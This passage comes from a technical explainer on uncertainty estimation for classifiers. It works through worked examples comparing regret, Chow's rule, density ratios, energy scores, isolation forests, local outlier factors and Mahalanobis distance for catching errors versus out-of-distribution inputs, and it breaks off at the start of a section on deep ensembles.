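The density ratio rises steadily from left to right, while the classifier's mistakes lie symmetrically around zero, so ranking inputs by the density ratio is no better than guessing at identifying mistakes. Ranking them by error probability is much worse than guessing at OOD detection, because nearly all OOD inputs are farther from the class boundary than the ID inputs. The example is contrived, but none of this comes from poor estimation, so a larger network or more training data would not change these numbers.

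### Finding reducible error

The regret is the part of the conditional risk that a better predictor could remove. If $p$ is the true distribution over labels at an input and $q$ is the network's, its form depends on the loss:

| Loss | Regret |
|---|---|
| Wrong label costs 1 | $p(y^*) - p(\hat y)$, where $y^*$ is the most probable label |
| Log loss, $-\log q(y)$ | $\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ |
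| Brier loss, the squared distance between $q$ and the observed label | $\sum_y (q(y) - p(y))^2$ |

Paplhám and colleagues consider a two-class model that assigns a probability of 0.55 to an image being a cat when the true probability is 0.9. The regret is 0.29 under the log loss, 0.245 under the Brier loss and zero when only the predicted label counts.

The best classifier in the example has zero regret at every input. Suppose a network has learned the boundary slightly wrong and outputs "right" only above 1. At $x=0.5$ it outputs "left", with an error probability of 0.88. The best classifier would be wrong there with probability 0.12, so the network's regret is 0.76. At 0, 2 and 6 its regret is zero. A ranking by regret puts the inputs between 0 and 1 first and ties all the others. The density ratio does not depend on the classifier, and at 0.5 it is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

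In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but a Bayesian learner can average the regret over the parameter values that remain plausible given the training data. Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, proved that if the loss is $\delta$ for abstaining and the regret for answering, the best rule is to abstain when this average exceeds $\delta$. The proof follows the same steps as the proof of Chow's rule, with regret in place of risk. Under the log loss, the average regret equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, so the best rule is to abstain when the mutual information exceeds $\delta$. This quantity was already a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, which researchers had introduced on other grounds.

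Franc and Paplhám also ran a simulation, fitting cubic curves to noisy data 3,000 times for each of several training-set sizes. Ranking by average regret always left the least regret among the accepted inputs. With few training points, ranking by total expected loss did almost as well, because most of the loss was still reducible. With more data, total loss mostly reflected noise and predicted regret poorly. Their model matched the process that generated the data, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether a neural network could estimate regret well.

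If a learner can represent the true probabilities, its regret shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, but the density ratio at $x=6$ stays at 6,000.

### What each goal rejects

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, set the two optimal rules side by side to explain why popular OOD detectors often rank a classifier's mistakes worse than plain MSP does. One proposition restates Chow's rule: with an abstention cost of $c$, reject an input if its largest class probability is below $1-c$. The other concerns a detector that minimises its total share of wrong ID or OOD decisions. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, it should reject an input when

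$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

In the example, with a rejection cost of 0.1 and an OOD share of 10%, Chow's rule rejects inputs between about −0.55 and 0.55. The OOD rule rejects inputs above 4.38, so the two regions do not overlap.

Zhu and colleagues draw a similar picture with two normal classes, but they place OOD inputs in the gap between the classes as well as on the far sides. Both rules reject inputs in the gap, which they say is why MSP is a strong baseline for both tasks. On the far sides, MSP is close to 1, so a detector based on it accepts inputs it should reject.

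MSP can also fail when the new class looks much like the known ones. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, consider a classifier trained on all classes but one. Suppose it is trained on cats and dogs and later sees frogs. A blurred photograph has true probabilities of 0.3 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.6 for frog. The classifier has no frog class, so it splits all the probability between cat and dog in the same proportion and assigns 0.75 to cat. A second photograph, with true probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for frog, gets only 0.625 for cat. MSP therefore ranks the second photograph as more doubtful, although the first is three times as likely to be a frog.

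Narasimhan and colleagues call the best rule here the "precise opposite" of MSP, because it rejects when the top probability is above a threshold. But that threshold changes from input to input, so reversing MSP's ordering would not solve the problem. They prove that MSP can be arbitrarily bad in this setting, but not that it usually is.

Paplhám and colleagues give the most elaborate worked example, a one-dimensional regression problem in which they know the true curve, the noise and the training density. In one region the curve oscillates fast with little noise, in another the training density is 2% of its normal level, and in a third the noise is large. They trained a model on 50 points and used the best score for each goal to pick out 20% of the inputs.

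The best score for minimising risk rejected inputs in the noisy region. The best score for minimising regret rejected inputs where the fitted curve was wrong, and the best for OOD detection rejected inputs where there was little training data. Two further scores chose inputs for labelling, a task called active learning. One picked inputs whose labels were expected to improve the retrained model most, and the other picked inputs whose labels were expected to give the most information about the model's parameters. These two also selected different inputs. Paplhám and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of inputs in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.26 for risk and regret, at most 0.01 for risk and any other goal, and at most 0.35 for the remaining pairs. They designed the regions so that the goals would favour different inputs, so these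 figures show how far the best scores can diverge rather than how far they usually do.

### Weighing risk against regret

A user may care about both risk and regret. A hospital could want few wrong diagnoses among the cases that a system accepts, and also few that a better system would have got right. Paplhám and colleagues asked which rule accepts the most inputs while keeping average risk and average regret below set limits. They proved that it accepts an input when

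$$(1-\lambda)\,A^*(x) + \lambda\,E^*(x) \le \tau$$

where $A^*$ is the aleatoric part of the expected loss, $E^*$ is the regret and $\lambda$ is between ½ and 1.

The proof attaches a price to each limit, $\nu_r$ for risk and $\nu_\gamma$ for regret. Accepting an input earns one unit of coverage and uses up $\nu_r(A^* + E^*)$ of the risk limit and $\nu_\gamma E^*$ of the regret limit. It is worthwhile if

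$$\nu_r A^*(x) + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)\,E^*(x) < 1$$

Dividing by $2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma$ makes the two weights add up to one and gives the rule above. Regret never gets less weight than the aleatoric part, because it counts against both limits. The value of $\lambda$ is ½ when only the risk limit binds, which gives Chow's rule, and 1 when only the regret limit binds, which removes the aleatoric part.

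If one photograph has an aleatoric part of 0.4 and no regret, and another has an aleatoric part of 0.05 and a regret of 0.2, Chow's rule ranks the first, more ambiguous photograph as more doubtful because its expected loss is 0.4, against 0.25 for the second. The order flips once $\lambda$ passes about 0.64. Risk and regret give the same ranking wherever the aleatoric part is constant.

The theorem assumes that the weighted scores have no ties. This assumption fails when only the label counts, because regret is then exactly zero on many inputs, and an optimal rule may have to accept some of the tied inputs at random. No value of $\lambda$ makes the rule depend on the density ratio, so this family of rules does not cover OOD detection.

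### Out of distribution or out of scope

Guérin and colleagues describe the conflict without probabilities. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope. A perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside the scope. Because their definition gives each input one true label, Chow's risk is 0 inside the scope and 1 outside it, so the perfect monitor follows Chow's rule for labels without noise.

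In these terms, the brightened cat that the network still labelled correctly is OOD but inside the scope, and the ordinary frog that it got wrong is ID but outside the scope. Much like Jaeger and colleagues, Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should directly test how well monitors detect the network's errors, since anyone with labelled test data can count those errors.

The distinction also affects how to build a monitor. Developers usually fit one to the whole training set as a model of normal inputs, but one of the networks in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images are ID, so they should be included when fitting a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not when fitting one to catch errors. Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting a monitor that draws boxes around the features of each class. This change alone slightly raised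 the share of errors caught, from 0.75 to 0.77 averaged over 54 tests, while the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at about 0.68.

### When the orders agree

The conflict nearly disappears if all OOD inputs belong to new classes and the classifier rarely errs on ID inputs. Suppose 10% of inputs are OOD and the classifier mislabels 1% of the rest. OOD inputs then make up 92% of all failures, so a good OOD detector is also a good failure detector. If the classifier mislabels 20% of ID inputs instead, the OOD share of failures falls to 36%. Even when ID errors are rare, this agreement holds only for ID and OOD inputs pooled together. The density ratio may still rank the ID inputs in an order unrelated to their chance of being mislabelled.

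The orders can also agree because of where the OOD inputs lie. Move the OOD distribution in the example from a mean of 6 to a mean of 0, midway between the classes. The density ratio becomes

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} = \frac{e^2}{\cosh(2x)}$$

which is largest at zero and falls on both sides, just as the error probability does. The two scores now rank every input identically. Neither the classifier nor the ID data changed, so a benchmark in which one score does both jobs well may only show that its OOD images resemble mixtures of the known classes.

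### A stream with both kinds of failure

A deployed classifier usually meets hard ID inputs and OOD inputs in the same stream. If a share $\pi$ of the stream is OOD and every OOD input counts as an error, we can apply Chow's rule to the whole stream. The probability of failure is then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) = \frac{r(x) + \omega(x)}{1 + \omega(x)}, \qquad \omega(x) = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

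With an OOD share of 10%, it is 0.5 at $x=0$, 0.0004 at $x=2$ and 0.998 at $x=6$. The best order is now 6, 0, 2. Neither the density ratio nor the error probability gives this order.

The failure probability exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when $r(x) + (1-t)\,\omega(x) > t$, so the rule compares a weighted sum of the risk and the density ratio with a constant. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the general form, in which the weights depend on the penalty for accepting an OOD input and on how many inputs the system may reject. The rule reduces to Chow's if accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty, and to a threshold on the density ratio if ID errors carry none.

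Franc and colleagues reach a similar sum from a slightly different goal. Their system must accept at least a share $\kappa$ of ID inputs, and it minimises a mix of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The best score is

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha \kappa}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) had earlier proved that a threshold on such a sum is optimal. Even with complete knowledge, the best order for a mixed stream therefore depends on how bad it is to accept an OOD input compared with a misclassified ID input. Practical methods must estimate both terms and choose the weight.

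### Why a density is not enough

A detector can ignore $p_{\text{ood}}$ and flag inputs where $p_{\text{id}}$, estimated from the training data, is low. This assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, in which case the density ratio is a constant divided by $p_{\text{id}}$. In the example, −6 and 6 get the same score because they are equally rare among ID inputs, even though 6 is a typical OOD input and practically no OOD inputs occur at −6. Someone who doesn't know where OOD inputs will come from may be happy to flag both.

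What counts as "evenly" depends on how one measures the inputs. Suppose a feature $x$ between 0 and 1 has the density $2x$, so that small values are rare. Record its cube instead. Cubing squeezes small values together, and the density, now $2/(3x)$, is highest for exactly the inputs that used to be rare:

| | $x = 0.2$ | $x = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| ID density of $x$ | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| ID density of $x^3$ | 3.33 | 0.83 |
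| Density ratio, if OOD inputs are uniform in $x$ | 2.50 | 0.625 |
| The same ratio computed from $x^3$ | 2.50 | 0.625 |

The change of coordinates reverses the density ranking, although the inputs and their probabilities are the same. The ratio stays the same because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) makes this point about likelihood ratios in general, but adds that a good choice of coordinates may still help in estimating them.

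Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had failed to recognise pictures of house numbers as outliers, and researchers had mostly blamed inaccurate density estimates. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the problem remains even with a perfect density. Under mild conditions, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density constant, so that no input looks rarer than any other. Other changes of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs.

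Images can be left as pixels, but pixels are a convention too, and many detectors use a network's features instead, where the density is different. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density-based detector relies on prior assumptions about what an outlier is, and that its designers should state them. They do not conclude that densities are useless.

More ID data can't supply the missing half of the ratio either. If the OOD inputs in the example had a mean of −6 instead of 6, the training data would look the same, but the best order of inputs would run left to right instead of right to left. Franc and colleagues prove a general result for mixed streams that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm given only ID data is guaranteed to get close to the best rule, however many examples it has.

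Li and colleagues found the same dependence in real networks. They measured how far an image's features were from those of the training classes, using a distance that accounts for how the features vary together. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated the ImageNet training images from a given OOD dataset raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset worsened detection on others. They chose these directions using the OOD images themselves, which a developer would not have in advance, so the gain measures how much a detector loses by not knowing $p_{\text{ood}}$.

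## How do energy scores, isolation forests and local outlier factors work?

A developer who doesn't know where OOD inputs will come from can still use the trained network and its training data to detect them. The energy score uses only the network's logits. Isolation forests and local outlier factors are general methods for finding unusual rows in a table of numbers, and researchers have applied them to classifiers' outputs and hidden-layer activations.

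### Energy from the logits

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed scoring an input by its energy:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The name comes from free energy in physics. (Forecasters use "energy score" for something unrelated, a measure of how well a predicted distribution fits the observed outcome.) The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials add up to about 63, whose logarithm is 4.14, so the energy is −4.14. Higher energy means a less familiar input.

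The sum inside the logarithm is also the denominator of the softmax. At $T=1$ this gives a simple relation to the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = z_{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

For the cat, 4 − 4.14 is −0.14, and the exponential of that is 0.87, the MSP from before. MSP depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. Energy depends mostly on the size of the top logit, because with $K$ classes $-E$ exceeds it by at most $\log K$, or 2.3 for ten classes. The two scores can therefore disagree badly:

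| Logits | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 0 | −10.64 | 0.52 |
| 5, 0, 0 | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| 10, 0, 0 | −10.00 | above 0.999 |

The near-tie in the top row has the lowest energy of the three inputs, so it counts as the most familiar, although the network is close to guessing between two classes. The bottom row has the same top logit and no other logit close to it, yet its energy is higher. Raising any logit adds to the sum and lowers the energy, so a high second logit makes an input look more familiar, when a score meant to find errors should rank that input as more likely to be wrong.

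The size of the logits can carry information useful for OOD detection that the softmax removes. Liu and colleagues give a network trained on CIFAR-10 one CIFAR-10 photograph and one picture of a house number. The top softmax probabilities are 1.00 and 0.99, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

The main test used six outside datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0% with energy. The AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, the share wrongly accepted fell from 80.4% to 73.6% and the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. Energy needs no retraining or tuning, so even a modest gain takes little effort.

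### Does energy track the density of inputs?

Liu and colleagues explain these results by saying that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". If so, an ordinary classifier's energy score would estimate how common an input is under the training distribution.

Their argument starts from the training loss. At $T=1$, the usual loss for an input with true label $y$ is

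$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -z_y - E(x)$$

Training raises the logit of the true label and lowers the others. Energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit, so training should lower the energy of in-distribution inputs overall.

We can check this for a single step. If the logits could move freely, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ would change the energy by about

$$\Delta E = -\eta\left(p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

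where the $p_k$ are the softmax probabilities. For the photograph with probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the sum of squares is 0.77. If the label is "cat", the energy falls by about $0.10\,\eta$. If the label is "dog", it rises by about $0.65\,\eta$. So training tends to lower the energy of inputs that the network already classifies well and to raise it for those it gets wrong. That is some way from tracking how common an input is.

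A more serious problem is that adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. Logits of 14, 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 0, and therefore the same loss, but their energy is −14.14 rather than −4.14. The added number can vary from input to input, so two networks can give the same probabilities for every input and still rank the inputs by energy in completely different orders.

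The example from the previous section, with classes "left" and "right" centred on −2 and 2, shows how bad this can get. Logits of $-2x$ and $2x$ give exactly the right class probabilities. The energy is then −0.69 at $x=0$, −4.00 at $x=2$ and −12.00 at $x=6$, so the typical OOD input at 6 looks the most familiar. Its relation to the true density is

$$\log p_{\text{id}}(x) = -E(x) - \frac{x^2}{2} - \text{constant}$$

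The middle term is the same for both classes, so a classifier does not need it. Subtracting $x^2/2$ from both logits leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but makes the energy match the density exactly, up to a constant. Although the loss does not favour either network, the AUROC of the first network's energy for OOD against ID is 0.002, and the second network's is above 0.99.

In practice, training does restrict the logits somewhat. Averaging $\log p_k = z_k + E$ over the classes, and writing $\bar z$ for the mean logit, gives

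$$E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x) - \bar z(x)$$

The loss fixes only the first term. But with a linear final layer and plain gradient descent, the updates to the classes' weights sum to zero, so training does not change the average weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then shrinks these averages towards zero, and $\bar z$ with them. This leaves the average log-probability, which depends most on the very small probabilities.

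This suggests that energy reflects how small the other classes' probabilities are. With ten classes, an image with a top probability above 0.99 may leave a thousandth for each of the other classes or a millionth, a difference that barely affects MSP but changes the energy a lot. Removing the mean logit doesn't correct the ranking of near-ties, though. The input with logits of 10, 9.9 and 0 then has an energy of −4.01, still lower than the −3.35 of the input with logits of 5, 0 and 0.

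The formula also fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who tested temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and found that higher temperatures made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. At a very high temperature, ranking by energy amounts to ranking by the mean logit alone, which the loss does not control.

One of the paper's comparisons makes the density explanation less convincing. JEM is a classifier trained to estimate the density of its inputs as well as their labels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and three other datasets as OOD data, JEM's likelihood had AUROCs of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75, while the energy of an ordinary classifier had 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78. Density models of images are difficult to train and the two networks differ, so the gap may have other causes. Still, if energy worked because it approximated the density, one would expect a model trained for density to do at least as well.

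Liu and colleagues trained the energy directly by fine-tuning the network with a penalty for ID images with energy above one bound and outlier images with energy below another. The outliers came from a large collection of small photographs, with the CIFAR images removed. The share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell to 3.3% on CIFAR-10. An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, used the same photographs to train the network to give outliers more equal softmax probabilities, and reached 8.5%. Most of the improvement over the untuned scores therefore came from having examples of outliers, and a smaller part came from using energy.

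### Isolation by random splits

An isolation forest scores a point by how quickly random cuts separate it from the others. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) introduced it for ordinary data tables. Each tree in the forest works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the training points.
2. Pick a feature at random, then a split value at random between the lowest and highest values of that feature.
3. Send points below the value to one side and the rest to the other.
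4. Repeat on each side until every point is alone.

The path length of a point is the number of splits before it reaches its final cell. A point far from the rest usually has a short path. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* that the tree, unlike an ordinary decision tree, uses no labels to choose its splits.

Suppose the sample is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7. The first split falls uniformly at random between 0 and 7, so it has a 4/7 chance of isolating the 7. Isolating the 7 takes 1.5 splits on average, while isolating the 2 takes 3.3 because it requires at least one split on each side.

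Path lengths grow with the sample size, so the score divides by the average path length $c(n)$ for a tree built on $n$ points:

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $\bar h(x)$ is the mean path length over all trees, and $H_m$ is again $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For the five points, $c$ is 2.57, so the point 7 scores 0.67 and the point 2 scores 0.41. The *IsolationForest* implementation in Weka, a machine learning toolkit, builds 100 trees of 256 points each by default. With 256 points, $c$ is about 10.2, so a mean path length of 4 gives a score of 0.76, and a path of average length, $c$, gives 0.5. Implementations often stop splitting at a fixed depth and add the expected remaining path length for points not yet separated.

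Isolation forests are fast because they use small samples. Liu, Ting and Zhou report that running time grows linearly with the size of the dataset, that memory use is low, and that the method works well on data with many irrelevant features. In their tests, isolation forests compared well with the local outlier factor in AUROC and speed, especially on large datasets.

Those tables contained the outliers that the forest was supposed to find. In OOD detection, one usually fits the forest to ID data alone and then scores new inputs, which changes how it behaves. If we fit it to 0, 1, 2 and 3, every split lies between 0 and 3, so a query at 7 always ends up in the same cell as the 3 and gets the same score of 0.56. A query at 700 also gets 0.56. The score reflects whether an input is at or past the edge of the training data, but not how far past. With many features, an unfamiliar input can still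 get a high score if it is at the edge in many of them.

According to Cao and colleagues, cutting along one feature at a time also hides outliers that line up with clusters along the axes. For example, a query at (0, 10) is far from two tight clusters around (0, 0) and (10, 10), but an early split between the clusters puts it on the same side as one of them. Later splits fall within that cluster's narrow range, so the query gets about the same path length as a point on the cluster's edge.

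Several variants change the shape of the cuts. One uses slanted cuts that combine several features. Another, iNNE, draws a ball around each sampled point that reaches to the nearest other sampled point, and gives any query outside all the balls the highest possible score, 1. With balls around 0, 1, 2 and 3, queries at 7 and 700 would both score 1, even though 700 is much farther away.

Isolation scores are defined only by the procedure that produces them, so it is hard to say what a perfect forest would compute. *PIDForest*, by Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, starts from a definition instead. A point's score depends on the lowest data density in any box that contains it, and the forest is designed to look for such boxes.

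### Density compared with the neighbours'

The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander proposed in 2000, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. A user first chooses a number of neighbours, $k$. The k-distance of a training point is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. LOF then needs three formulas. The reachability distance from a point $a$ to a neighbour $b$ is

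$$\text{reach}_k(a, b) = \max\{\text{k-distance}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

where $d$ is the ordinary distance. Taking the maximum means that any point very close to $b$ counts as equally far from it, which stops tiny distances within a cluster from causing large swings. The local density of $a$ is one over its average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_k(a)$:

$$\text{density}_k(a) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \text{reach}_k(a,b)\right)^{-1}$$

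LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the point's own density:

$$\text{LOF}_k(a) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \text{density}_k(b)}{\text{density}_k(a)}$$

A local outlier factor near 1 means that a point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that it is more isolated than they are.

With the training points 0, 1, 2 and 3 again, $k=2$ and a query at 7, the query's nearest neighbours are 3 and 2, at distances of 4 and 5. Their k-distances, 2 and 1, are smaller than these distances, so the reachability distances are also 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5. The same average is 1.5 for each training point. For the point 3, it is the mean of 1 and 2. The query's density is therefore 1/4.5 and each neighbour's is 1/1.5. Dividing the neighbours' density by the query's gives an LOF of 3.0. All four training points have an LOF of exactly 1.

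Unlike the isolation forest's score, LOF keeps rising as the query moves away. At 700 it would be 465.

Because LOF is a ratio, the same gap can count as large in one place and small in another. If we add a looser group of training points at 100, 110, 120 and 130, and a second query at 134, each query lies 4 beyond the last point of a group.

| Query | Distance to nearest point | Distance to second nearest | LOF |
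|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 134 | 4 | 14 | 1.13 |

The distance to the second nearest point ranks 134 as less familiar than 7, but LOF ranks 7 as much less familiar than 134. Cao and colleagues call a point that differs from its neighbourhood, like 7, a local anomaly, and one that differs from the whole dataset a global anomaly.

Which ranking is better depends on why one group is looser. If the loose group consists of varied photographs of a well-known class, larger distances between points are normal, and LOF correctly adjusts for them. If the network has seen few examples there, the lower density is a reason for doubt, and LOF removes this signal by comparing each point's density with that of its neighbours. The choice of $k$ also matters. A cluster of five odd training points looks normal when $k$ is 3, because each point's nearest neighbours are all in the cluster, but isolated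 when $k$ is 20, because most of them are outside it.

To score a new input, a local outlier factor detector must find the input's neighbours among the stored training points. This can be slow for a large training set, whereas an isolation forest only has to follow one path through each tree.

### Distances to classes and to neighbours

Two simpler scores often appear beside these, and both usually use the features of a hidden layer. The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to neural classifiers in 2018, measures how far the features $h$ of an input are from the nearest class mean:

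$$M(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class means. Dividing by the covariance makes a departure count more in a direction in which the training features vary little. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 away from the mean along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and one 2 away along the second has a distance of 4. Nearest-neighbour distance is just the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th closest training example. Sun and colleagues proposed it as an OOD score in 2022. It assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but like LOF it has to keep the training features.

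Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) found that Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than untuned energy on both CIFAR-10 (93.3% against 91.9%) and CIFAR-100 (84.1% against 79.6%). With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted more OOD images than energy on CIFAR-10 (37.1% against 33.0%) but far fewer on CIFAR-100 (54.0% against 73.6%). They note that Mahalanobis distance has settings to tune, sometimes with extra data, so energy was simpler to use.

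Le Lan and Dinh found that densities depend on the choice of coordinates, and so do all these feature scores, though in different ways. Measuring one feature in millimetres instead of metres leaves the isolation forest unchanged, because it picks each split within the feature's own range. Mahalanobis distance also stays the same, as it does under any invertible linear map of the features. LOF and nearest-neighbour distance can change completely, because the feature with the larger numbers then determines which points are neighbours. Cubing a feature can change the ranking produced by any of these scores.

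### Softmax outputs or hidden features?

An outlier detector finds whatever is unusual in its input, so the choice of input matters as much as the formula. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) started with image networks pre-trained on a large photograph collection and fine-tuned one for each of five classification tasks. They then fitted an isolation forest to each network's softmax outputs on held-out validation images and tested it on six outside datasets per task.

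With two classes, the softmax output reduces to a single number because the two probabilities add up to one. A good classifier's outputs are mostly close to 0 or 1, so an isolation forest can easily isolate the few in the middle. The forest therefore flags evenly split predictions, much as MSP does, whether the photograph is unfamiliar or ambiguous. This means it partly measures uncertainty, although it is meant to detect OOD inputs.

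An isolation forest can also rank inputs differently from MSP. Diers and Pigorsch trained with label smoothing, which lowered the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.82 with ten classes. An output of 0.99 would then be unusual, and a forest could in principle score it as slightly anomalous, while MSP would always rank it as safer than an output of 0.82.

These are their AUROCs for OOD against ID, each averaged over the six outside datasets:

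| Training data | MSP | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Car models (196 classes) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Cassava leaf diseases | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On average, the forest does no better than MSP. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 depends on one outside dataset. When the OOD images were photographs of cars, the forest reached 0.94 and MSP 0.70. Without the cars, MSP is slightly ahead, by 0.93 to 0.92. CIFAR-10 has an automobile class, so a network that confidently labels those photographs as automobiles is correct. MSP scored poorly on them only because the test counted a familiar class from another dataset as OOD.

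The forest's large loss to MSP on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain. With a hundred classes, a random split usually uses the probability of a class unrelated to the image, which might make odd outputs difficult to isolate. But the number of classes can't be the whole reason, because the forest beat MSP with 196 car models.

Diers and Pigorsch also trained a supervised gradient boosting model to distinguish the same softmax outputs from those for food photographs, which served as sample outliers. Its average AUROC was 0.92. As with energy fine-tuning, training on sample outliers helped more than changing the scoring formula.

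Other researchers use hidden layers, where an input can look unusual even when the softmax output is confident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020) fits an isolation forest to features from the last convolutional layer of a network trained on the known kinds of lesion. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks With Isolation Forest* (2021), Luan, Gu and colleagues monitored one or more hidden layers of a running network with either an isolation forest or LOF. They judged LOF promising on precision, recall, F1 score and accuracy, and on its speed in testing. Those first four measures depend on the threshold, so they don't show which detector ranked the inputs better.

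Khallaf and Sharoff also used hidden features in their recent study of simple and complex sentences, described earlier. They measured uncertainty by applying an isolation forest, LOF and Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's embeddings, the features it computes for each sentence, alongside scores based on softmax probabilities.

Training shapes a hidden layer's features to separate the known classes, and it may discard information that would distinguish a new class from them. If a network maps a fox and a dog to the same features, no detector that works on those features can tell the two apart, however well it estimates distances or densities.

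### Boundaries, sparse regions and noisy labels

The table compares the scores on the "left" and "right" example, using the true class probabilities and logits that average zero. It also includes a case where annotators mislabel 40% of the inputs in a narrow band around $x=2$, and the network has learned this. The nearest-neighbour distances are approximate values for 1,000 training points.

| Score | $x=0$ | $x=2$ | $x=2$, noisy labels | $x=6$ |
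|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus MSP | 0.5 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.4 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Energy | −0.69 | −4.00 | −0.71 | −12.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Distance to 10th neighbour | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.9 |

MSP and energy respond to the class boundary at 0 and to the noisy labels, and both rank the OOD input at 6 as the safest. They always produce the same order when there are two classes and the mean logit is zero. The distances are largest at 6, so they rank that input as the least safe. They don't respond to the noisy labels, because mislabelling doesn't move the training inputs and barely changes the class means if the band is narrow.

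Both distances also rank 0 above 2, but only because few training inputs lie between these two classes. If the classes overlapped heavily, many training inputs would lie near the boundary, and nearest-neighbour distance would be small where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. An isolation forest has the same limitation.

With a large training set, LOF would be roughly 1 at both 0 and 2, because the density changes smoothly and each point is about as crowded as its neighbours. It would be well above 1 at 6. LOF is therefore less affected by the sparse region between the classes than the other feature scores here. This is useful if rare but ordinary inputs should be accepted, but a drawback if the errors occur near the class boundary.

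With three or more classes, energy can miss label noise as well. Suppose the softmax probabilities for an ambiguous photograph are 0.6 for cat, 0.399 for dog and 0.001 for frog, and those for a clearer one are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. If the logits average zero, the energies are −2.78 and −2.62. The ambiguous photograph has the lower energy because the network gives frog a probability of almost zero. Energy therefore ranks it as more familiar, even though its predicted label has a 40% chance of being wrong.

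## How do ensembles measure uncertainty?

The energy score, the isolation forest and the other scores in the previous section need only one trained network. An ensemble has several networks trained for the same task, so we can also measure how much their predictions differ. If networks that fit the training data equally well disagree about a new photograph, the training data do not determine its label.

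### Many networks, or one network many times

A deep ensemble is the more direct way to get several predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a short recipe:

1. Give several networks of the same design different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order.
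3. Run a new input through all of them and average their class probabilities.

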